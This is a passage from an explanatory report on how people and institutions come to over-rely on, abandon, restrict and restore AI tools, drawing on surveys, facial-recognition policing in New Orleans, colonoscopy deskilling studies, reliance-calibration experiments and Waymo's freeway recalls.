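People often choose badly what to check. Studies reviewed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) found that users treated ChatGPT's fluent style or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Users also trusted models more when the models flattered them. If the benefits office's staff checked 200 clumsily worded drafts and the errors were in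 the fluent ones, they could catch fewer than the ten wrong drafts expected in a random sample of that size.

### Undisclosed use

Staff may keep using AI secretly after a ban, as some Italians probably did during the block on ChatGPT. The software company PagerDuty found that 66% of office professionals had used AI tools for work even though they thought the tools were not permitted, according to TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*. The computer maker Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that more than 70% of them used AI every week, and that up to a third did so without oversight from their IT department.

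These figures need some caution because both companies sell technology to employers, and concern about unapproved tools may help their sales. Employees who use a tool that the IT department does not supervise are also not necessarily hiding it. Neither survey compared similar employers with and without bans, so the surveys cannot establish whether bans cause employees to hide their use of tools.

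Unclear rules may explain some of this use. Fortune (2026) reports that 34% of workers did not know which tools their employer had approved. Only 21% said they had ever received a warning about AI policy, although 78% of executives wanted to discipline people for unauthorised use.

Undisclosed use can reduce errors. Suppose the benefits office bans its system, but staff secretly use it for 30% of decisions and accept whatever it drafts. Errors fall from 100 to 85 because the system is more accurate than the staff. But if an update raises the system's error rate to 20%, errors rise to 130. Managers would have little chance of finding the cause because they believe the office no longer uses the system.

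### Facial recognition in New Orleans

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition, later allowed it again with limits, and then discovered that officers had been ignoring those limits. Civil liberties were central to the dispute, so the ban was not simply a reaction to a technical failure. The case still shows what happened to oversight as the rules changed.

The city council passed the ban in December 2020, a month after a local news site revealed that the police had been using the technology despite years of denials. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance* (2020), the original proposal would also have created approval, oversight and reporting rules for the city's entire surveillance system. The final version left those rules out, so the council banned a few tools but gave up a way to find out how the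 police used the rest.

Less than two years later, killings had reached numbers last seen in the years after Hurricane Katrina. In July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to let the police use facial recognition to investigate violent crimes, and it listed 39 crimes that qualified (Insurance Journal, 2022). New Orleans was one of several places rethinking blanket bans, according to Security Journal Americas' *Facial recognition ban reversed by New Orleans City Council*. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Louisiana objected that there was no evidence the technology would reduce violence.

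The council hurried the return of police facial recognition. It passed the safeguards two weeks after approving the technology, and it dropped the requirement for a judge or magistrate to approve each request. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports that criminal court judges wanted more information about the technology before taking on that role. The council could have given them time to get it.

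The new rules still looked strict. Police had to send a still image to a state centre, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match. Police also had to report their searches to the council. But investigators complained that the process took too long and often produced no match. According to police records, it helped in only one case that led to an arrest after October 2022.

From early 2023, Project NOLA, a private nonprofit, gave officers a faster alternative. It operated more than 200 cameras that compared passers-by with its own watch list and sent matches to officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) found that the network had played a role in dozens of arrests, including at least four arrests of people charged only with nonviolent crimes. None of these cases appeared in the reports that the police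 had to give the council.

As a result, nobody could say how well the technology worked. Project NOLA claimed to have helped with at least 34 arrests, but neither it nor the city published a full list of cases. Without one, outsiders could not count the false matches or find out what officers had done to confirm a suspect's identity.

The police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 and began a review of how many officers had used them, how often the matches were wrong and whether using the alerts had broken the law. The pause strengthened oversight insofar as it prompted this review, but it was incomplete from the start because Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts and passed on suspects' locations by phone, text and email.

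Officers were still sending photographs to Project NOLA in November 2025, according to emails described in Stanley (2026), *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*. In one email, the group's founder told a detective that he had reactivated her account. Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes the programme, but his report relies on police records that a privacy researcher obtained. The records he cites end in November, so he can only infer that the practice probably continued into 2026.

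The council considered a new law to authorise the system. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that the council postponed its decision in September 2025. It eventually declined to pass the law. Kirkpatrick had argued that the city could legally run its own live system, with limits such as a ban on identifying people at protests. The privacy organisation EPIC replied that police who had evaded modest restrictions should not receive more authority. Legal use would be easier to supervise only if officers started keeping the records they had failed to provide under the old law.

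Police in New Orleans concealed their use of facial recognition before the city banned it, and they used the live network under a law that allowed some searches. The case therefore does not show that the ban caused the secrecy. A slow approval process probably gave police more reason to look for alternatives. Austin and San Francisco are clearer examples of police evading a ban. Officers there secretly asked police in neighbouring towns to run searches for them, according to The Washington Post.

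### Lost records and lost practice

Refusing to use an AI system cuts off information about its errors, as in the hot stove effect. Random checks at the benefits office would find about eight errors a month at the system's usual error rate. If an update quadrupled that rate, the checks would find about 32, and managers would notice quickly. An office that had stopped both using and testing the system would miss the change.

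Checking only the most suspicious drafts would make the error rate look too high. Managers would see 28 errors in 200 checks, or 14%, when the true rate is 5%. The office therefore needs some random checks to measure the rate, even though these catch fewer errors.

Good records can also support a decision to stop using a system. Police in Tampa, Florida, tried live facial recognition in 2001 and logged its matches. As Stanley recounts, the ACLU obtained the logs, which showed that the software had made many errors and had never correctly identified anyone in the police database. The department then admitted that it had not used the software for months because it was ineffective.

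Supervisors who stop using AI may also lose practice at checking its output. There is little direct evidence of this, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) suggests that practice could matter. Raters working without AI help were right 75.1% of the time in an early wave and 82.7% in a later one, though other changes between the waves may also have contributed. By the later wave, AI assistance no longer improved the raters' accuracy, so an organisation that returns to AI after a long break may need to reconsider what help it gives its checkers.

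A loss of that size would do only modest harm at the benefits office. If the share of errors that staff catch when they check a wrong draft fell from 80% to 72%, targeted checks would leave 25 errors instead of 22. The harm would be much greater if staff forgot where the system tends to fail and had to go back to checking at random, which would leave 42 errors.

Withdrawal can also pressure developers to fix faults. It seems to have done so with OpenAI in Italy and Anthropic after the Fable 5 order, but a government has far more influence than most customers. If a single clinic cancels its contract, a large vendor has little reason to redesign a product.

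### Skills without the AI

People who sometimes work without AI may keep the skills they need to catch its errors or take over when it fails. Short experiments suggest that those skills can suffer quickly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some participants had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems but not for the last three. They solved fewer of those three and skipped more than people who had worked alone throughout. More people dropped out of the group without AI, which may have exaggerated the gap, so the researchers ran a second experiment to address this.

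*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people for four weeks. After using an AI to help them spot misinformation, participants judged new items alone, and their accuracy on those items declined from week to week. The decline may reflect dependence on the AI, but tiredness within each session could also explain it.

If heavy reliance makes people worse at working alone, the swing itself causes errors. Suppose that after a month of accepting every draft, the benefits office's staff make 120 errors in the next month, working alone, instead of 100. Alternating would then average 85 errors a month instead of 75. Regular unaided work might prevent some of this loss, but the best-known medical study casts doubt on whether it is enough.

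In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors used the system on some days and not on others, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

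Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it would be striking if their detection rate fell by a fifth in three months.

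AI may not have caused all of the drop in detection. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, counting those done with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways that the researchers could not measure, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

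Even on days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before they had AI. Something other than AI may have lowered detection on all days, or the doctors may have become less attentive in general and AI made up for only part of the loss. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy, which matters more for cancer, barely changed.

Budzyń and colleagues say their result could mean that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI. If doctors in those trials had become worse at working without AI, comparing results with and without it would have made AI look better than it was. This is possible, but it assumes that AI caused the fall in Poland.

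A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill after doctors completely stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

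| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first stage and the last. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a substantial loss. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss caused by AI, and some of them performed few colonoscopies after the AI was removed. The doctors also judged the size of polyps by eye.

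Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. The loss may therefore be a temporary lapse in attention that disappears once doctors know the AI will not return. If so, switching AI on and off from day to day could harm unaided work more than withdrawing it completely. But the studies also differed in their patients, AI systems and measures of detection, any of which might explain the results.

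Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that study "a reassuring signal". But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons other than AI.

None of this research shows how often people should work without AI to keep their skills. Johnson found no study of switching that measured skills over the long term, and only two that tested people's manual performance afterwards. One found no difference from constant automation, while the other found a slight decline. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work under both conditions. Researchers could use such trials to compare breaks from AI lasting a day, a week and a month.

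## Helping users rely on AI when it is right

Researchers have found several ways to make people more willing to use an AI system that makes mistakes, but fewer of these help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Increasing use alone helps when the system is better than the alternative but does harm when it is worse.

### Two reliance rates

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a way to separate these effects. People answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Without the first answer, a researcher can't tell whether someone followed the AI or would have said the same thing anyway. The method sets aside cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start and calculates two rates from the rest:

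- Correct switching is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right.
- Correct resistance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

Suppose a new design raises correct switching from 50% to 70%, while correct resistance falls from 60% to 40%. People now follow right advice 70% of the time, up from 50%, and wrong advice 60% of the time, up from 40%. The gap between the two rates is still ten percentage points, so people follow more advice overall but are no better at telling good advice from bad.

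Whether this helps them depends on how often the AI is right when they disagree with it. In 200 disagreements where one side is right, the results would be:

| Disagreements in which the AI is right | Right final answers before | Right final answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 200 | 115 | 95 |
| 100 of 200 | 110 | 110 |
| 150 of 200 | 105 | 125 |

The developer of an accurate system can therefore make users better off just by persuading them to use it more. But if an update breaks the system, the same persuasion makes them worse off, and they are no more likely to notice the wrong answers.

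### Letting people adjust a forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. In their first study, 288 people predicted how 20 high-school pupils had ranked on a standardised maths test. All of them learned that a statistical model was available and that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule any ten of the 20.

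The amount of control people had over the model's forecasts hardly mattered, as long as they had some. In a second study with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. About 71% chose it when they could move the forecasts by up to ten or five percentiles, and 68% when the limit was two. Most people did not move the forecasts as far as they were allowed, and those with a limit of two moved them by 1.3 percentiles on average.

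People who could adjust the model's forecasts were more accurate, mainly because more of them used the model. This does not show that they adjusted the right forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's adjustments often made a model's forecasts worse. Allowing only small adjustments limits that damage.

A tight limit also prevents people from correcting a serious error. If someone mistypes a pupil's record and the model puts her at the 20th percentile when she belongs at the 80th, a user who can only move her to the 22nd cannot fix the error. Users then feel in control but can do almost nothing about the errors that matter most. Allowing people to overrule half of the forecasts by any amount was nearly as popular, and would let them fix such an error.

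This fits Li and colleagues' finding that people accept AI more readily as an adviser than as a substitute. The preference for control is not specific to machines, since people in a supplementary study were also more willing to use another participant's forecasts if they could modify them.

### Showing that an algorithm learns

Participants in the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion thought that people learn from their mistakes better than models do. If that belief is one reason for the aversion, evidence that an algorithm learns should reduce it. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) ran seven preregistered studies for *How to overcome algorithm aversion*. According to The Living Library, an online research digest, they found that clearly showing people that an algorithm can learn from past mistakes raised their trust in it and made them more likely to prefer its predictions to a human's.

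A label may be enough to make people use an algorithm more. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (Chacon, Kausel and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies in which 1,167 people had a financial incentive to do well on an investment or healthcare task. Participants used algorithms with a "learning" label more than those without one.

A demonstration of improvement gives users better evidence about a system than a label, which rests only on the vendor's word. The belief that algorithms cannot learn is false in general, since developers retrain their models, but it is often true of the system in front of the user, because a deployed model may not change at all between updates. The imaginary pharmacy's system might make the same mistake with the next child's dose however often the pharmacists corrected it. After a failure, the pharmacists need to know whether anyone has fixed that fault, and they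 cannot tell this from the system's general ability to learn.

Emphasising that an algorithm can learn may also backfire. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) found that consumers were less forgiving of a brand after its algorithm made a harmful error if the algorithm used machine learning or had human-like features. These consumers were judging a company after its algorithm had done harm, while participants in the other studies were choosing whose predictions to use. Perhaps an ability to learn makes an algorithm look more promising before an error and more blameworthy after one, but no study here tested both reactions in the same people.

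### Presenting the algorithm as the usual method

Presenting algorithms as the usual method narrows the gap in how harshly people judge human and algorithmic errors, as described earlier, and also changes which method they would use next. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025), participants read about a failed test. In one story, an admissions officer or an algorithm had missed 16 of 30 college applicants who would never graduate; in the other, a human analyst or an algorithm had missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers. Each story presented either humans or algorithms as the conventional choice, which 85% of the field used and which the organisation depended on and had used for ten years.

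Participants then said whether humans or algorithms should do the job in future. These are the shares who recommended whichever had just failed the test:

| Who failed the test | Humans are the usual method | Algorithms are the usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions officer | 55% | 18% |
| Admissions algorithm | 11% | 19% |
| Loudspeaker analyst | 48% | 7% |
| Loudspeaker algorithm | 6% | 31% |

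The framing removed the preference for humans in the admissions story and reversed it in the other story, largely by making people harsher on humans. If a school told its staff that the algorithm was now standard, they might not overcorrect after the algorithm's next error, but they might also be quicker to dismiss a colleague who was right.

The errors were identical in every version, so the framing could not have helped anyone judge accuracy from the test itself. Ten years of widespread use may be some evidence of quality, but organisations can also use a bad method for years. The studies were not preregistered, and participants only gave opinions about fictional organisations and did not have to rely on either method.

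### Warnings and confidence figures

The adjustable-forecast experiments offer little support for the idea that stating a model's error rate in advance softens the shock of an error. Everyone in them knew the model's average error before choosing, yet most people rejected the model when they could not adjust it. In the 2015 experiments, by contrast, people who knew nothing about the model's performance tended to choose it. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but a stated error rate may put people off in much the same way as seeing the errors.

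Explaining why a system errs can restore people's reliance on it. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, this happened even when the automated aid was too unreliable to justify that reliance. A warning about errors, with or without an explanation, helps people distinguish right outputs from wrong ones only if it identifies the outputs they should doubt. For example, a radiologist who is told that a tool often misses tumours behind the heart knows where to look, whereas a warning that it misses 8% of tumours applies equally to every scan.

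A confidence figure on each answer can do this more precisely. In one of the tasks used by Srinivasan and Thomason, people answered two-choice science questions and got 67% right on their own. A simulated AI gave confidence figures spread evenly between 50% and 95%, and it was right as often as each figure implied. Suppose a person is equally likely to be right on every question and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. When they disagree, she does best to switch whenever the AI's confidence is above 67%. She should then be right this often:

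(17/45 × 67%) + (28/45 × 81%) ≈ 76%

The fractions are the shares of questions on which the AI's confidence is below and above 67%, and 81% is its average accuracy on the questions above that level. Her 76% accuracy is higher than the 67% she gets on her own and the AI's average of 72.5%.

The benefit depends on the AI's confidence figures being accurate. The researchers also built an overconfident AI that was right only about 70% of the time when it showed 80% confidence. A person using the same rule would switch to its answer whenever it showed more than 67%, although it was more accurate than she was only when it showed more than about 75%. She could find out which of the two systems she had only by learning how many of its answers were right.

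### AI that sometimes withholds advice

An AI system can decline to answer instead of showing low confidence. At the imaginary benefits office, the 200 most doubtful of the 1,000 drafts contain 35 of the system's 50 errors. If the system leaves those 200 cases to the staff, who make errors in 10% of cases, the staff will get 20 wrong. The other 800 drafts contain 15 errors, so the office makes 35 errors in total. This is better than accepting every draft, which leaves 50, but worse than having staff check the 200 doubtful drafts, which leaves 22. Declining to answer therefore suits an office whose staff would not check the drafts carefully.

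Abstention might also affect how people treat the advice they do receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on this with 455 people. Each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. One group received advice every time. The other learned that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful, and it then gave no advice on two of the middle decisions. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

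Among the roughly 30% of people who rated their own financial skills highest, 38% of those who had always received advice switched, compared with 53% of those whose AI had sometimes abstained. Among everyone else, 73% switched with constant advice and 68% with abstention, a difference that could be due to chance. People's response to abstention varied with how skilled they thought they were, but their actual accuracy did not predict it.

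The results also suggest that people can become less willing to accept advice without seeing it fail. Among self-rated experts who always received advice, acceptance after a wrong initial answer fell from 57% early on to 41% later, even though the AI's advice was always sound and nobody learned whether any answer was right. This decline was only marginally significant, but it is a reason not to attribute all disuse to errors. Acceptance did not fall when the AI sometimes abstained from giving advice.

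Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that weighing constant advice tires people who feel able to decide for themselves. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained. But the researchers estimate that this explains only about two points of the 15-percentage-point difference in acceptance, so most of the difference must have another explanation.

Because the AI never gave bad advice, the experiment could not detect overreliance. A design that made experts accept all of its advice would have looked like a success. The AI also withheld advice at random, so the experiment did not measure the main benefit of a system that abstains when it is likely to be wrong.

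### Answering first and slowing down

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied cognitive forcing, or making people think before they accept advice, for example by having them answer before they see the AI's answer. Srinivasan and Thomason note that such measures reduce overreliance, and they tested a simpler version in a later experiment. When a person's trust was high, they showed the AI's answer but made the person wait ten seconds before responding, which reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

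They also tried a delay for people whose trust was low. The screen displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the answer appeared, although the system was doing no extra reasoning. The delay made little difference, which is fortunate because any trust it added would have been unjustified.

The adjustable-forecast experiments suggest why the order matters. People who saw the model's forecast before making their own ended up 8 percentiles away from it on average, while people who forecast without seeing it were 19 away. Seeing a good forecast first prevented very large errors. Answering first should therefore give people some protection against bad advice, but also lead them to make less use of good advice.

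Several of the experiments on other measures can't test this. Schemmer and colleagues, Srinivasan and Thomason, and Wolczynski and colleagues all had every participant answer first, to see who changed their mind. Their results may therefore understate overreliance among people who see the AI's answer straight away, as most chatbot users do.

### Adapting support to a person's trust

The best evidence that support can help users tell right AI answers from wrong ones comes from support that changes with the user's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to rate their trust out of 10 after each question, and used the rating to decide what the AI would show next. If trust was below 5, the AI gave a short argument for its next answer. If trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its next answer might be wrong. Doctors diagnosing imaginary patients and laypeople answering science questions both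 made better decisions as a result.

Giving everyone the same explanations every time worked less well. Always showing arguments for the AI's answers even lowered the doctors' accuracy. The researchers suspect that people who saw many misleading arguments stopped trusting the good ones.

In a final experiment, they replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and gave 30 people ordinary answers and another 30 the adapted support. Each question had only two options, so their results convert directly into the two reliance rates:

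| | Ordinary answers | Adapted support |
|---|---|---|
| Correct switching when trust was low | 35% | 56% |
| Correct resistance when trust was high | 44% | 58% |
| Final accuracy when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

Across these moments of low and high trust, people who got ordinary answers followed right advice about 17 percentage points more often than wrong advice. With adapted support, the gap was about 32 points, so people were better at telling right advice from wrong. In the invented example, by contrast, the gap stayed at ten points.

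The groups were small, and so was the model, which dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current systems. A more serious obstacle is that everyday software has no direct measure of how much its user trusts it. The researchers tried to infer trust from each person's answers and the AI's, but their best estimates correlated at only about 0.5 with the trust people reported. Asking users how much they trust the AI after every question might be tolerable in an experiment, but not in a clinic with 200 scans to read.

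High trust may also be justified. If the AI is far more accurate than its user, showing the user a list of reasons to doubt it could lead them to reject correct answers. A better rule would compare the user's trust with the AI's actual accuracy, which the researchers propose as future work. They also warn that designers could use a model of a user's trust to manipulate them.

### Explanations and apologies

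Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they have had mixed results. Schemmer and colleagues asked about 200 people to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. Everyone saw an AI's prediction for each review, and half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right exactly half the time.

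The highlights raised correct switching from 29.6% to 38.9%, while correct resistance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a change well within chance. The researchers conclude that explanations reduced disuse without simply making people rely more. Without highlights, people rejected right advice about 70% of the time, almost as often as they rejected wrong advice, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The researchers nevertheless regard the 71.9% as a sign that these people could recognise wrong advice.

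With highlights, people followed right advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31% of the time, which looks like a modest improvement. That improvement is uncertain because the data are also consistent with people resisting wrong advice about ten points less often, which would have cancelled the gain. People with highlights raised their accuracy from 54% to 56% after seeing the advice, while those without them became slightly less accurate.

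Later studies found different trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to more correct switching than explanations that only listed features, but to less correct resistance than no explanation. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found that when 126 people classified images, explanations alongside confidence scores improved correct resistance but reduced correct switching. Neither result is clear evidence that people got better at telling when the AI was right, since the first design made them lean towards the AI and the second made them lean away from it.

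*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the most recent experiment, directly tested whether people could tell correct AI advice from incorrect. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but they made people more likely to follow the AI by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations help people distinguish correct advice from incorrect.

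Giving people the underlying evidence may be more promising, because it gives them something to check besides the AI's own argument. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. However, people who already doubted the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence, and the study did not establish which came first.

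After an AI system makes an error, an explanation is useful if it helps people predict where else the system may fail. A pharmacist who learns that the system confuses pounds with kilograms knows which doses to recheck and can keep using it for the others. An apology alone may make her more willing to return to the system, but it doesn't help her recognise the next wrong dose.

### What the meta-analysis can detect

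*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combines 89 results from 32 experimental studies of measures to reduce algorithm aversion. On average, the measures reduced aversion by 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the context in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, reducing it by 0.55 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, there is about a 65% chance that a randomly chosen person who experienced such a change would be more favourable to the algorithm than a randomly chosen person who did not. For the average measure, the chance is about 56%.

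The average effect is larger than the average preference for humans over AI in the meta-analysis by Li and colleagues, which was 0.15. The two averages come from different sets of studies, but the comparison suggests that fairly mild measures could remove a typical preference for humans.

An intervention can reduce aversion to algorithms without helping people rely on them appropriately. Making people accept everything an algorithm produced, for example, would reduce aversion as far as possible. To detect overreliance, a study has to include wrong advice and count how often people accept it, and a combined aversion score does not show this count separately. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of telling people how many others found an algorithm useful, and of describing the task in more objective terms. Both approaches might reduce aversion to a bad algorithm just as much as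 to a good one.

A more useful meta-analysis would separately pool the rates at which users accept right and wrong AI advice. This could show which measures widen the gap between the two rates and which raise both.

### Feedback and the next failure

Much of the evidence, including the experiments on adjustable forecasts, conventional framing, abstention and adapted support, comes from single sessions and cannot show whether people would behave the same way a month later. Good habits may not last. In the four-week study of misinformation described earlier, people became less accurate on their own after using an AI's help.

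Some of the experiments show what happens after further errors within a session. In the third study of adjustable forecasts, 818 people made ten forecasts, learned how well they had done and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more likely to choose it again, and they thought more highly of it. Their preference therefore lasted through a round of ordinary errors, though it might not last after a blatant one. Adapted support was tested more severely, because people saw the simulated AI fail about nine times while answering 30 questions. Participants in the framing studies learned about only one failed test.

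A measure that makes people more forgiving of AI errors can also keep more of them using bad tools, a drawback that grows over time. In the earlier hot stove example, users quit after two errors in a batch of five, and by 50 outputs 57% had dropped the good tool while under 1% still used the bad one. If reassurance persuaded them to quit only after three errors in a batch, just 8% would drop the good tool, but 17% would still use the bad one. Users would not face this tradeoff if they could tell the tools apart sooner.

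To rely on AI when it is right, users need to know which of its answers were right. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, an adviser's record affected people's reliance only when they received feedback. A confidence figure is of limited use to someone who can't check whether it is accurate, and a claim that a system learns means little if nobody can see it improve. Adapted support relied on people learning the correct answer after every question, because otherwise their trust would have had little to do with the AI's performance. Adjustable forecasts and conventional framing can raise use without feedback, which makes them easier to introduce but more dangerous when the system performs badly.

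Where feedback is slow or missing, users can partly compensate by testing a system on questions whose answers they already know. On 20 such questions, a system that is 90% accurate would get at least 17 right about 87% of the time, while one that is 70% accurate would do so only about 11% of the time. The test takes a few minutes and puts nobody at risk. But the questions people can already answer tend to be easier than the ones they need help with, so they should choose the hardest questions they can mark.

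## How institutions can restrict and restore AI use

A user who distrusts an AI system can test it, ignore it or stop using it. A hospital or a regulator can also limit the system to certain uses, demand its records and set terms for its return. In a graduated response, the institution sets thresholds before anything goes wrong. After a failure, it restricts only the hazardous uses, investigates, publishes conditions for return, brings the system back in stages and keeps monitoring it.

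### The parts of a graduated response

Suppose the staff of the imaginary pharmacy recheck 200 of the system's 1,000 doses each week, and agree in advance to restrict it if they find nine or more errors. At the system's usual 2% error rate, they would expect to find four, and would find nine or more by chance about once a year. If the rate rose to 5%, which is no better than the pharmacists' rate, they would find nine or more in about two of every three weeks. If an update broke the system for children and raised the overall rate to 11.8%, they would almost certainly find nine or more in the first week.

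Counting errors isn't enough to catch a rare disaster, so the pharmacy also needs a severity threshold. A single tenfold overdose might be enough reason to stop using the system for that group of patients the same day. Managers who have agreed on these rules beforehand are less likely to panic after a shocking error or explain away a series of routine ones.

After the tenfold overdose, the pharmacy stops using the system for children, looks for the cause and tells the vendor what it would take to resume use. For example, a corrected version might have to get every one of a set of old children's prescriptions right. The set should be large, because a system that still got 1% of prescriptions wrong would pass a test of 50 prescriptions 61% of the time, but a test of 300 only 5% of the time. If the corrected version passes, pharmacists check every child's dose for a month, then a sample.

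Nobody seems to have compared institutions that respond this way with similar ones that ban a system outright or carry on. The support for each part is uneven:

| Part | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Thresholds set in advance | Analogy with clinical trials, whose organisers decide beforehand what results would stop the trial |
| Restriction limited to the hazard | Expected-harm calculations, when the institution can tell which cases are hazardous |
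| Investigation | Aviation's long record, which has many other possible causes |
| Published conditions for return | Single cases, such as Italy's terms for ChatGPT |
| Staged return | Analogy with drug approval, and the logic of small tests |
| Monitoring afterwards | Direct evidence that repairs to AI systems can fail |

### Waymo on the freeway

The evidence for monitoring comes largely from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into freeway lanes where work was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

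This account comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a recall notice that Waymo had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It began installing new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them, and remote staff could give more help to a car that entered one. The notice lists no standard that the updated cars had to meet before carrying passengers past closures, such as handling a set number of them correctly.

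Incidents continued after the fix. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of it spread widely. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's later recall documents listed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None led to a collision or an injury.

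On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the new incidents happened after the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the 18 May incidents (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority, but kept its service on city streets. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

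By the test for overcorrection, this restriction looks about right. The hazard was closed lanes, but the cars did not reliably recognise them, and Waymo's earlier attempts to keep the cars out had failed. A narrower ban on entering closed lanes would have depended on the cars recognising those lanes. A regulator in that position has to base the restriction on something it can identify, and a freeway is easy to identify.

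The restriction also leaves Waymo room to learn. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The conditions for return are less well defined. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but it has set no timetable, and "reliably" could mean one mistake in 100 closures or one in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. It could run many of these in simulation or on a closed course, if the DMV accepted that they resemble real closures.

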